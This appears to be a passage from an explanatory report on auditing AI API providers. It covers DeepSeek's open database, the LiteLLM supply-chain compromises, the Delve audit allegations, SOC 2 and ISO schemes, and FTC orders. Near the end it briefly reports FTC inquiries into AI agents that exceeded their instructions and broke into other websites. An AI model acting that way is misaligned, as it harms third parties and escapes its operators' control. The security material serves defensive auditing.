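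Wiz told DeepSeek about the problem before publishing, and DeepSeek "promptly secured" the database. In its announcement, Wiz didn't say how DeepSeek did this, how long it took, or whether DeepSeek replaced the exposed keys. Closing the database keeps new visitors out, but any key copied earlier would keep working until DeepSeek revoked it. Wiz also reported no evidence on whether anyone else had found the database first.

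### The audit test for an open database

Checking keys and counting requests at an API gateway doesn't protect a database that people can reach by another route, as they could here. An auditor who tested only the endpoints in DeepSeek's API documentation would have missed the fault.

A scan from outside the company would have found the open database. The auditor collects all the provider's internet addresses, from public records as well as the provider's own list, and tries every port on each. Each address has 65,535 usable ports, so scanning 30 addresses requires about two million attempts, which takes 33 minutes at 1,000 attempts a second. Whenever something answers, the auditor tries to use it without a password. Scanning only the two standard web ports would have been much faster but would have missed the database.

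The date of the scan matters too. If an auditor had scanned DeepSeek in December and the company had opened the database in January, the audit would have been accurate but would not have protected users. A company that scans itself daily finds such a mistake within a day, while one that scans monthly takes about two weeks on average. The auditor should therefore ask for the results of regular scans and check how quickly staff dealt with the problems found.

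DeepSeek's logs also contained complete API keys, a separate fault that an auditor would have found by searching the logs for keys, as in the earlier API tests. If DeepSeek had removed the keys before storing its logs, the open database would still have exposed the chats, but not keys that could be used to send requests in someone else's name.

### Exposed keys and missing checks in 2026

The trade in stolen keys continued after Microsoft's lawsuit. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen AI keys powering an autonomous hacking tool that was for sale on criminal forums, so the keys' owners were paying for attacks on other people. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes thieves who use stolen access to run relay services, as Storm-2139 did.

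These reports describe the demand for keys but not how many are exposed. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) provides counts for model hubs, websites where developers share AI models and run small applications that let other people use them. It covers 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, with data from September 2024 to December 2025.

| What the automatic analysis found | Applications | Share of the total |
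|---|---|---|
| Outdated software with a known flaw that can let an attacker run commands | 139,475 | 14.3% |
| A possible flaw that lets a user's input run as a command | 1,442 | 0.15% |
| A possible leak of secrets through public logs, although the developer had followed the official instructions | 936 | 0.10% |
| A hidden backdoor | 27 | 0.003% |

The first three rows show possible weaknesses, not successful attacks. An application may contain outdated software without using the faulty part. Gu and colleagues checked a sample of the suspected log leaks by hand and confirmed many of them. They found thousands of applications affected by some type of secret leak, including keys written directly into code.

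The 936 applications are a small share, and their developers were only partly at fault. The hubs tell developers to store keys on a protected settings page instead of in the code, and these developers did. But a program can still print its key in its log, for example when it reports an error, and some hubs let any visitor read the logs. An auditor who checked only where the keys were stored would have passed all 936 applications. A better test is to store a test key as instructed, make the program print it, and try to read the log from another account.

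Gu and colleagues also found authorisation failures in the hubs themselves. Hugging Face lets a user into a private application with a signed token, a temporary pass that the server can verify without looking it up in a central list. Hugging Face didn't cancel the old tokens when an application changed owners, so an attacker could create tokens in advance and use them to enter the application after the transfer.

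Another failure came from how Hugging Face built web addresses for applications. It joined the user's name and the application's name with a hyphen, but also allowed hyphens in both names. The application "name" by "user-app" and the application "app-name" by "user" therefore received the same address. If another website displayed one of these applications, an attacker who created the other could put malicious code on that website.

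The hubs did better at separating applications from one another. Gu and colleagues looked for several known weaknesses in this separation and found none in any of the three hubs. But users of the same application could share a running copy of it, and the hubs didn't automatically delete one user's temporary files before the next user arrived.

These figures don't measure how often commercial API customers expose their keys. Many hub applications are public experiments, and a company with a security team may take more care. But an insurer's mistakes may stay hidden until a thief or an auditor finds them, whereas researchers can inspect a public application's code and logs. The authorisation tests also apply directly to a commercial service. An auditor can create a token, transfer the file or project to a second test account, and fail the provider if the old token still works.

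## LiteLLM: what a security certificate attests

A company that uses several AI providers has several API keys to protect, and it may keep them all in one program. LiteLLM, for example, is a gateway that passes each request to the chosen provider and tracks the cost. According to TechInformed, it gives developers one interface to more than 100 models. If the insurer used LiteLLM, anyone who broke into the gateway could take the insurer's keys for every provider.

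In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM. The first attack became public within a week of an anonymous accusation that Delve, a start-up whose software helps firms prepare for security audits, had faked audit results. Delve had reportedly handled LiteLLM's certificates, but LiteLLM traced the attack to a tool that Delve didn't make or run.

| Date in 2026 | LiteLLM's software | Delve and the certificates |
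|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Attackers publish malicious versions of Trivy, a tool LiteLLM uses | The accusation against Delve is in circulation |
| 20 March | | Delve denies it |
| 24 March | Attackers publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM | Delve offers its customers free repeat audits |
| 26 March | | A press report links Delve to LiteLLM's certificates |
| 30 March | LiteLLM releases a clean version | LiteLLM announces that it will renew its certificates |
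| 27 May | An employee's file exposes a master key | |
| 8 September | | LiteLLM announces a new SOC 2 report |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the exposed key | |
| 21 October | The attacker publishes another malicious version | |

### The attack in March

Many developers install LiteLLM from PyPI, the public library of Python packages. On 24 March, attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 there. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both versions searched a computer for cloud logins, database passwords and environment variables, which are settings that often hold API keys. They sent what they found to an address that LiteLLM didn't own. Version 1.82.8 also ran every time Python started, so it could steal secrets even when nobody was using LiteLLM. The attack was discovered because a bug in the malicious code caused a crash.

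Accounts differ on how long people could download these versions. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert for England's health service, gives 13:38 as the time PyPI blocked them, almost three hours after the upload. A week later, PyPI recorded about 3.5 million LiteLLM downloads a day. At that rate, people would download about 97,000 copies in 40 minutes and 430,000 in three hours. Many of those would be older, safe versions, so neither number is a count of victims. A customer who relied on the shorter estimate might not replace stolen keys, but LiteLLM's own advice used a wider window, up to 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted the packages.

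Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the theft to Trivy, a program that scans software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes new versions, didn't pin Trivy to a specific version, so it ran a malicious one. Trivy ran in the same environment as the steps that publish releases, where the publishing passwords were stored as environment variables. The attackers could therefore read the passwords, and early evidence suggests they used them to upload to PyPI without going through the build system.

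Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service and users of its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, were not affected because neither the service nor the image relied on the malicious packages from PyPI.

### What an accountant signs in a SOC 2 report

At the time, LiteLLM advertised a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate. SOC 2 is an attestation report devised by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and signed by an independent accounting firm. Its criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses which of the others to add, if any.

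The company also has a large say in the rest of the scope. Its managers describe the system the report covers and list the controls they believe meet the criteria. The accountant judges whether the description is fair and the controls are good enough. The managers may leave out a supplier, such as the cloud company that hosts the service, and refer readers to that supplier's own report. They also list what customers must do themselves, such as removing former employees' access.

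A Type I report covers how the controls are designed on one date, and a Type II report also covers how they operated over a period, often three to twelve months. If a company requires a second engineer to approve every release, the accountant could read the rule and look at the settings for a Type I report. For a Type II report, the accountant would draw a sample from a list of all releases in the period and check whether a second engineer approved each release in the sample.

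A Type II report includes the tests and their results, so a reader can see that, for example, two of 25 releases had no approval. The accountant may record such exceptions and still give a favourable opinion. A SOC 2 badge on a website shows neither the tests nor their results, but customers have good reason to settle for it because it saves time. LLM Gateway, another service that routes requests to AI models, presents its Type II report as a replacement for months of security questionnaires.

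Bastion's *LiteLLM PyPI Supply Chain Attack* lists the SOC 2 criteria that bear on attacks like the one in March. Applied to the causes that LiteLLM reported, they suggest what an accountant could have asked:

| Weakness in March | Relevant SOC 2 criterion | What an accountant could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The build system ran whichever version of Trivy it was given | CC8.1, changes to the system | The approval for each change of version |
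| Trivy shared an environment with the publishing steps | CC6.1, access | A list of the secrets each step can read |
| Publishing passwords were permanent | CC6.1, access | The age and expiry date of each password |
| The company depended on an outside tool | CC3.2 and CC9.2, risks and suppliers | The risk assessment for Trivy |

The criteria are much broader than these questions, and none requires a company to pin its scanner to a specific version or separate the steps of its build system. One accountant might consider LiteLLM's arrangement inadequate, while another might accept it because the company reviewed its own code and controlled who could log in. The attack therefore doesn't prove that LiteLLM's earlier report was false, since an honest accountant could have signed it.

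SOC 2 also doesn't require the accountant to read a program's source code. In April, after a report through its bug bounty programme, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in the part of its gateway that checks API keys. An attacker could use the flaw to send unauthorized commands to the database behind the gateway. A penetration test might find such a flaw, but only if the testers test that part of the gateway.

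### The accusation against Delve

Delve's software collects the evidence for an audit, and the company promised to get customers through the process much faster than usual. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused it of inventing evidence, writing conclusions that audit firms merely signed, and skipping major requirements while telling clients they had met them all. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* adds that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error.

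Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied the accusation. Delve said that its software shows evidence to the auditors and drafts a report for the customer to edit, but that licensed auditors test the controls themselves and issue the final report. Customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve argued that the reports had similar wording because many customers adopt the same standard controls, and it described its ready-made policies and board minutes as templates that customers had to correct and complete.

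This explains some of the similarity. Two small companies with the same controls could honestly describe them in the same words, and an error in a template would appear in every report based on it. It wouldn't explain identical test results for companies with different staff and histories. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence than the wording, because they should record which cases the auditor examined, when, and whom the auditor interviewed. If the conclusions came before the tests, the accountant signed somebody else's judgement rather than just using a prepared draft to save typing.

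Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later admitted in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company "fell short" of its own standard as it grew. Kaushik said that Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, had stopped all automation that touched the auditors' work, and was putting customers in direct contact with their auditors. Delve's first reply had defended its audit firms as established and accredited. By dropping some of them, Delve concedes that they weren't good enough, but not that any report was fake.

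Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen internal data and mixed it with fabricated claims in a smear campaign. This defence partly supports the accuser, because if the attacker stole the audit-tracking spreadsheet from Delve, as Kaushik says, the spreadsheet is genuine, although someone could still quote it misleadingly.

Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* and WeMoral both report that Delve parted ways with Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed it. WeMoral also mentions a class action. Both are weak sources for these claims, and neither the split nor a lawsuit establishes whether the auditors did their work.

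The link to LiteLLM rests on a TechCrunch article of 26 March, which TechInformed cites. LiteLLM didn't name Delve when it announced its new audits four days later. It is still unknown whether its old report was sound, and that would be true even if every accusation against Delve were correct, because a company with a worthless report can still have good controls. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) made this point on behalf of another Delve customer, saying that its controls existed and that the open question was whether Delve and the outside auditors had checked them properly.

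IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability may also fall on customers that relied on flawed certificates. An insurer that had accepted such a certificate as its only check on a supplier would have little other evidence to show a regulator.

### A new report and an old key

On 30 March, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would renew SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 with Vanta, another maker of compliance software, and look for independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* said on 8 September that the renewal was complete. It mentioned an independent auditor but didn't name the auditor, and it didn't mention ISO 27001. LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* lists only SOC 2 Type II as an audit the company has passed.

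The two announcements were 162 days apart. If the auditor's test period began after the first, it lasted at most a little over five months. A customer has to open the report to find the exact dates and the auditor's signature.

A serious control failure preceded LiteLLM's SOC 2 report. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explains that on 27 May a configuration file in a public code repository contained the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental system for running AI programs that write code. Staff soon noticed, replaced the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. It was still valid when the report came out 104 days after the leak, and an attacker used it on 10 October.

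The platform stored a login token for the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, where the company keeps its code. The token had the owner's full permissions and had already passed the two-factor check, so the attacker could use it to change every repository without providing a second factor. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers and searched other internal systems, mainly for API keys to AI models, the same kind of keys that Storm-2139 had resold.

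A company could have a current SOC 2 report and a leaked master key at the same time for several reasons. The report may have left out the Agent Platform because it was an experiment. The leak may have fallen outside the test period. The auditor may have tested a sample of exposed keys that didn't include this one. If a company had leaked 20 keys in a year and failed to revoke one, a random sample of five would miss the failure 75% of the time. With so few cases, the auditor should check them all. The auditor may also have found the failure and recorded it as an exception, in which case only customers who read the report would know.

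If the managers did exclude the platform, they underestimated its importance because it was labeled "experimental". An auditor can avoid this mistake by starting from the asset instead of the company's list of systems. For LiteLLM, that means listing every token that can change the released software and finding where each is stored. This search would have led the auditor from the owner's account to the Agent Platform.

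Another control failed after the report came out. LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the company's office, to approve it. In the week of the attack, the company relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to approve the packages. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the old rule anyway, though with more risk of being noticed.

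A September report that described the stricter rule could have been accurate when it was issued and out of date six weeks later. Companies often cover the gap since the last test period with a "bridge letter", in which managers state that the controls haven't changed significantly, but no auditor tests that statement. A customer who depends on a particular control can instead have a contract that requires the supplier to give notice before weakening it.

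LiteLLM had improved its defences after March by separating the steps of its build system and starting to sign its Docker images. But in October, as LiteLLM later acknowledged, its own build system made, signed and published the malicious version. The signature was valid because a signature shows which key signed a file, not whether the file is safe. This time the public Docker images were malicious too. The company published the malicious files at about 11:40 UTC, noticed shortly before 13:00 and had PyPI freeze its copies by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because staff had to wake the people who could remove them. Customers on the private enterprise release were not affected.

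In November, the security firm Trail of Bits finished a review of LiteLLM's code under a programme it runs with OpenAI. LiteLLM said it would release fixes over the following weeks, sending those for the most severe faults to a private channel first. The review may have found faults outside the scope of a SOC 2 audit, but it wouldn't necessarily have covered a forgotten key in another system.

### ISO certificates and government authorisation

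ISO/IEC 27001, which LiteLLM had also advertised, is an international standard for how a firm manages information security. The firm decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks to its information, chooses safeguards and keeps reviewing them. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and the firm must justify any it leaves out. An independent certification body audits the result. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. It states the scope but doesn't include the auditor's tests, so a customer learns less from it than from a full SOC 2 Type II report.

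ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It requires a firm to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess how they may affect people, and manage their data and development. Most of the detailed security controls are in ISO/IEC 27001, so a firm could do all this well and still forget to revoke a leaked key. For a customer concerned about its API keys, the AI certificate is therefore not a substitute for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

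The American government's scheme for cloud services, FedRAMP, gives the supplier less choice. Its controls come from the fifth revision of SP 800-53, a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedRAMP's standard sets contain 156 controls for low-risk systems, 323 for moderate-risk ones and 410 for high-risk ones. An assessor tests the controls, a federal agency decides whether to authorise the service, and the supplier must then keep reporting on its weaknesses. The supplier still has to define the service's boundary, but it can't drop a control just because its own risk assessment ranks that control low.

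SP 800-53 was not written for AI. In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of overlays, which adapt the catalogue to a particular use by selecting controls and adding detail. The proposal covered generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the developers of AI models. The overlay for developers is the most relevant to a company that has to protect model weights. An overlay changes what a FedRAMP assessor tests only if FedRAMP or the agency adopts it, so a supplier that claims to follow one should name the version and show who tested it.

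The same AI model can fall under different schemes depending on where a customer buys it. In January 2025, Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its own management of AI. That June, it announced that US agencies could use Claude for work at FedRAMP's high level through Amazon Bedrock, a service in Amazon's cloud. The authorisation applied to Amazon's government service, so a customer who sent the same prompt to the same model through Anthropic's own API, which used different computers, keys and logs, couldn't have relied on it. Anthropic's certificate didn't cover how Amazon handled its customers' keys. Neither the certificate nor the authorisation would cover LiteLLM if a customer put it in front of either service.

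### Rate limits and weights

None of these schemes sets a maximum number of requests, and none has a dedicated test for the theft of model weights. An auditor reaches both subjects through more general requirements:

| Scheme | Rate limits | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The accountant tests them if the company lists them as a control | Access criteria apply if the system in the report includes the weights |
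| ISO/IEC 27001 | Controls on capacity and networks apply, and the firm sets the limit | Access controls apply if the firm includes the weights in its scope |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The firm decides, after assessing its risks | The firm decides, after assessing its risks |
| FedRAMP | The supplier must protect against attacks that overload the service, and a rate limit is one way | Access and encryption controls apply to weights inside the boundary |

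The general requirements suit model weights better than they suit rate limits. Ordinary access rules cover the weights as long as the company hasn't left a copy out of the audit's scope. For rate limits, the requirements are mostly about keeping a service running, so a limit that does little against linked accounts could still pass.

A company can ask for a stricter SOC 2 test by adding criteria from another source, such as the AI Controls Matrix, whose API control includes protection against model theft. The accountant would then have a written requirement for judging how the company detects linked accounts. Without that requirement, an insurer that wants to know about rate limits has to look for them in the report's list of controls, and ask the provider if they aren't there.

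## The FTC's order against Illuminate Education

A company that buys a SOC 2 audit chooses its own auditor and strongly influences what the report covers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can order an audit on stricter terms when it finds a company's security unfair or deceptive. In June 2026 it issued such an order against Illuminate Education, which sells schools software for recording attendance, grades and test results. Illuminate doesn't develop AI, but the same law applies to companies that do.

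### A former employee's key

Illuminate kept students' records in Amazon's cloud. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, an employee with administrator privileges left in April 2018, and the company never disabled that person's access key, which works much like an API key. On 27 December 2021, an intruder got in with the key and created a new account that bypassed the second login factor. Over 13 days, the intruder copied 787 database backups containing the records of more than 10.1 million students. The records, which Illuminate had not encrypted, included birth dates, disabilities and disciplinary incidents.

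Illuminate noticed the intrusion on 8 January 2022 because several of its websites had stopped working. The intruder had been deleting database resources as well as copying them, and might have gone unnoticed for longer by only copying them. Illuminate paid a ransom, but the intruder didn't return all the data, and the company can't confirm that no copies remain. A rule to replace keys every 90 days would have disabled the key the intruder used by the end of July 2018, more than three years before the break-in.

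An outside firm had already warned Illuminate in January 2020, when it gave the company's security a "C" and listed weak access control among the major problems. When the firm returned in February 2021, Illuminate still hadn't fixed that problem.

The company had also promised some school districts that it would notify them of a breach within 24 or 48 hours. The first notices went out between March and July 2022. In October 2023, Illuminate identified nearly 387,000 more affected students. It should already have deleted some of the stolen records, such as those of a former customer in New York from about 2011 to 2013.

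All this is the FTC's account. Illuminate settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

### What "reasonable security" means

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a deception case, the FTC compares what a company said with what it did. Illuminate had told districts that it encrypted student data, so its unencrypted backups were enough to contradict that claim. Two of the three charges alleged deception, one about security and one about prompt notice.

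The remaining charge was unfairness, which doesn't depend on any promise. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

The FTC argued that the breach exposed students to fraud and to the disclosure of their disabilities, that families had no way to learn about the weaknesses, and that the remedies were cheap and easy to get. These remedies included a regular review of who still had access.

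The FTC calls security that passes this test "reasonable". According to the digital-rights group CDT (2017), the agency first brought security cases over misleading privacy policies, and in 2005 began to argue that unreasonable security was unfair whatever the company had said. CDT counted more than sixty security cases in all. The Act doesn't mention passwords, keys or encryption, so a company has to infer what is reasonable from earlier cases, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of each safeguard. A company that keeps only its customers' business addresses can reasonably do less than one that keeps children's medical details.

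### LabMD and the order that was too vague

This flexibility helps the FTC bring a case, but it makes an order hard to enforce. The agency learned this from its case against LabMD, a laboratory that tested samples for cancer. The appeals court recounts the case in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (Tjoflat, 2018).

Around 2005, somebody installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the computer of LabMD's billing manager, against company policy. The manager's shared folder contained a 1,718-page file with the names, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people. A security company, Tiversa, downloaded the file in 2008 and offered LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the file to reach the FTC.

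The FTC filed a complaint against LabMD in 2013. An administrative judge dismissed it because the agency hadn't proved that anyone had suffered, or was likely to suffer, substantial injury. The commissioners reversed that decision in 2016 and ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. *FTC Finds Unauthorized Data Disclosure is "Substantial Injury" to Consumers* (2016), by the American privacy group EPIC, quotes the commissioners' view that disclosing sensitive medical information is a substantial injury in itself.

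The appeals court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been unfair, but still struck down the order. It imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD's programme lacked some safeguard, *x*. An FTC expert would testify that a reasonable programme needs *x*, and an equally qualified LabMD expert would disagree. Because the order didn't mention *x*, the judge would have no basis for choosing between them. If the judge required *x* anyway, the FTC could come back for *y* and then *z*, until the court was managing the company's security.

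The court suggested that a narrower order might have survived, such as one requiring LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs. Most of the FTC's existing security settlements had the same weakness as the LabMD order, according to Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018). The law firm expected the agency to start tailoring its orders to the faults it had found.

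The FTC's *Decision and Order* against Illuminate is much more specific:

| Subject | LabMD order, 2016 | Illuminate order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' access | No specific rule | Ends within 30 days after the person stops needing it |
| Employees' login | No specific rule | A second factor that resists phishing; no codes by text message or telephone |
| Encryption | No specific rule | Databases of personal information, in storage and on outside networks |
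| Testing | "Regular" | A scan for weaknesses every four months and a penetration test every year |
| Outside assessor | Anyone with a listed qualification; others need FTC approval | The FTC approves each one |
| Length | 20 years | 10 years |

An expert could hardly argue that an account still active a year after its owner left meets a 30-day limit. Other terms in the Illuminate order, such as "properly configured" firewalls and "strong" passwords, leave more room for dispute. A court might still accept them, because the LabMD decision binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and Illuminate is based in Wisconsin.

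### What Illuminate has to do

The FTC proposed the order in December 2025 and made it final on 5 June 2026, after changing two parts in response to public comments. It applies to "covered information", meaning information from or about an individual consumer that Illuminate handles for its products. Students count as consumers under this definition, even though Illuminate's customers are schools.

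Within 90 days, Illuminate must have a written security programme and an employee responsible for it. That employee must report to the board every year and within 30 days of a breach. The company must assess its risks yearly. It must know what personal information it holds and where, establish what normal activity on its systems looks like, and respond to anything unusual. It may not leave unprotected access keys on its systems or in the cloud. Employees may access only the information they need for their work, and customers may access only their own information.

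Illuminate also has 90 days to delete personal information that it doesn't reasonably need to serve its customers, unless a customer asks it to keep the data. It must publish a schedule stating why it keeps each kind of information and when it will delete it. The proposed order was weaker because it let the company keep anything retained "in connection with" its services. EPIC objected that this phrase could cover almost any secondary use, and the FTC agreed to the stricter wording in its reply.

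Every year, the company's chief information security officer must certify that Illuminate has carried out the order and knows of no serious failure that it hasn't corrected or reported. The officer can honestly sign this while unaware of a problem such as a forgotten key. If Illuminate has to notify any American government body about a breach of personal information, it must also send the FTC a report within 14 days. The report must give the cause, if known, and the number of people affected.

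### Who checks, and against what

Illuminate proposes the outside assessor, and an FTC official can reject the choice for any reason. The assessor checks Illuminate against the order's list of requirements for the security programme. The assessor must use procedures "generally accepted in the profession", but the order doesn't name SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 or any other scheme. Illuminate may reuse an assessment made for another regulator if it covers everything in the order.

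The order fixes several problems that came up with LiteLLM and Delve:

- **Scope.** Illuminate must tell the assessor about its networks and every system that holds personal information, and the assessor decides what to examine. The company can't drop a system because its managers consider it experimental.
- **Evidence.** The assessor must name the documents, samples, tests and interviews behind each finding, and explain why they are enough. No finding may rest mainly on what managers say.
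- **Effort.** The report must state how many hours each member of the team worked. Two hours of work on a company with millions of records would be hard to explain.
- **Changes.** If Illuminate replaces a safeguard during the period, the assessor must judge the new one for the time it was in use.
- **Old findings.** Each report must say what happened to the weaknesses in the last one. Illuminate's "C" grade in 2020 came with no such obligation to the FTC.

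Illuminate must not hide or misstate any important fact. The assessor must keep the working papers for five years and hand them over within ten days of an FTC request, without claiming that they are confidential. The FTC could therefore check whether the tests came before the conclusions, which outsiders can't do in Delve's case.

These checks are slow. The first assessment must cover at least 180 days of the new programme, and the assessor then has 120 days to finish. If the order took effect on 5 June 2026 and Illuminate used all the time allowed, the dates would be:

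| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Security programme in place | 90 days | 3 September 2026 |
| First period ends, if it lasts 180 days | 180 days | 2 March 2027 |
| Assessor finishes | 120 days | 30 June 2027 |
| Report reaches the FTC | 10 days | 10 July 2027 |

Later assessments cover two years each, until ten years after the order. Illuminate has to send these only if the FTC asks for them, so a bad report could stay in the company's files. Illuminate sends the annual certificates and breach reports without being asked, but it writes them itself.

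The FTC can also demand documents, interview employees who agree, and send its own staff to pose as customers.

### What a violation costs

Illuminate paid the FTC nothing for the breach, because the agency can't seek civil penalties for a violation of Section 5 alone. A member of the public complained that the settlement only required security measures the company should have had already. The FTC replied that it could seek penalties if Illuminate violated the order. In December 2025, the FTC listed the maximum as $51,744 per violation.

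Each day of a continuing violation can count as a separate violation. If Illuminate left a former employee's account open for 100 days beyond the 30-day limit, a court could impose at most 100 × $51,744, or about $5.2 million, though it could choose much less. The FTC would first have to sue and prove the violation. Filing the suit would also extend the order to ten years from the filing date, unless the FTC lost.

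An order differs from a certificate because violating it carries a penalty. If LiteLLM had been under a similar order when it failed to revoke its master key, the FTC could have gone to court over that failure. A customer with only a SOC 2 report would have had to rely on its contract.

### The same terms at an AI provider

Suppose the FTC imposed the Illuminate terms on the company that runs the insurer's model. The claim letters contain names and medical details, so they would be covered, as would the provider's logs of prompts and answers. The terms would apply to the attacks and mistakes in earlier sections as follows:

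| Event | Do the terms apply? |
|---|---|
| A former engineer can still read the prompt log | Yes, after 30 days |
| One customer opens another's claim letter | Yes; customers may reach only their own information |
| A database of chats and keys is open to the internet, as at DeepSeek | Yes; the terms on logins, encryption and stored keys all apply |
| A thief makes images with a stolen key, as Storm-2139 did | Only if the key also gives access to people's information |
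| A rival collects 16 million answers | Only if the answers contain people's information |
| An intruder copies the weights and nothing else | Probably not |

The order does not mention rate limits, but they could still matter if they protected personal information. If the provider fails to check who owns each file, a thief limited by the earlier token bucket could still try 86,450 files a day from one account. The provider's risk assessment should identify this danger. An ownership check would be the proper fix, though a tighter limit would slow the thief.

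The order provides less support for a limit meant only to keep the service running. The FTC's *Illuminate Education, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) mentions availability among the aims of the security programme, but the final order lists only security, confidentiality and integrity. The final order still prohibits a provider from misleading people about whether their information would be available.

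Model weights are usually not information about a consumer, so the order would give them only some incidental protection. If a provider stored them on the same network as its prompt log, the firewalls and login rules for the log would help protect the weights too. The order also requires monitoring of "all" the company's networks and systems, which, read literally, includes a separate store for weights. But the order's stated purpose is to protect personal information, so a provider could dispute an assessor's request to test who can read the weights.

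If a model has memorised personal details from its training data and somebody can make it repeat a claimant's name and diagnosis, its weights arguably contain covered information. The order's definition includes information the company has "used" or "retained", but the FTC wrote it for school records, and nobody has tested it on a model.

Some of the order's terms would fit an AI service badly. Its safeguards include restricting incoming connections to approved internet addresses. That works for a database, but a public API has to accept requests from customers wherever they are. The deletion rules could also make it harder to detect distillers, since a provider may want to keep prompts for months to find linked accounts. The provider would have to argue that it reasonably needs those prompts to serve its customers.

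An order against a real AI provider would have different terms, because the FTC adapts each order to the faults it alleges. The agency would have a stronger case for including a rate limit if it showed that the lack of one had injured consumers. After LabMD, it would also do better to specify the limit, for example a maximum number of failed file requests per organisation per hour, than to ask for "reasonable" rate limits.

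Section 5 of the FTC Act is broader than the Illuminate order. If a provider advertised one model and served a cheaper one, or billed for tokens it hadn't used, the FTC could treat this as deception even if no personal information leaked. The FTC would need evidence from inside the provider, which it can compel the provider to produce.

### Rytr and the inquiry of 2026

The agency has recently been reluctant to act against AI companies without evidence of harm. In 2024, it accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, of helping people produce fake customer reviews. Rytr settled and agreed not to offer any service for writing reviews. On 22 December 2025, less than three weeks after the Federal Register published the proposed Illuminate order, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order.

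The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says that the original complaint against Rytr never described a legal violation. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint didn't allege that anyone had published a false one, or that Rytr knew of any. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a real review. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the Rytr order in 2024 and chaired the agency by the time it was set aside, had compared the case to blaming the makers of pencils and printers for false advertisements.

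The White House had told the FTC to review its past orders and drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, calls the Rytr decision the first result of that review. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the agency will want evidence of harm to consumers before it calls an AI product unfair.

Unlike Rytr's case, Illuminate's involved stolen records and broken promises. An AI provider that lost its customers' prompts after advertising strong security would resemble Illuminate. The FTC would be unlikely to target a provider whose rate limits merely let a competitor copy its model, because the main victim would be the provider itself.

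On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The companies had disclosed cases in which their AI agents went beyond their instructions and broke into other organisations' websites. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) says that the agency had opened the inquiry that summer.

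On 14 October, the FTC sent both companies document demands of more than 50 pages each. On 26 October, it demanded that Anthropic executives testify, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Such demands let the agency gather evidence before it decides whether to sue, and they don't mean it has found a violation.

The break-ins may be hard to fit into an unfairness case, because the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and the owners of the websites weren't necessarily the AI companies' customers. Deception may be easier to prove. The October demands covered marketing materials and privacy policies as well as security incidents and safeguards, according to a person familiar with them cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency could use those documents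 to compare the companies' promises with their conduct, as it did in Illuminate's case.

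## California's mandatory cybersecurity audits

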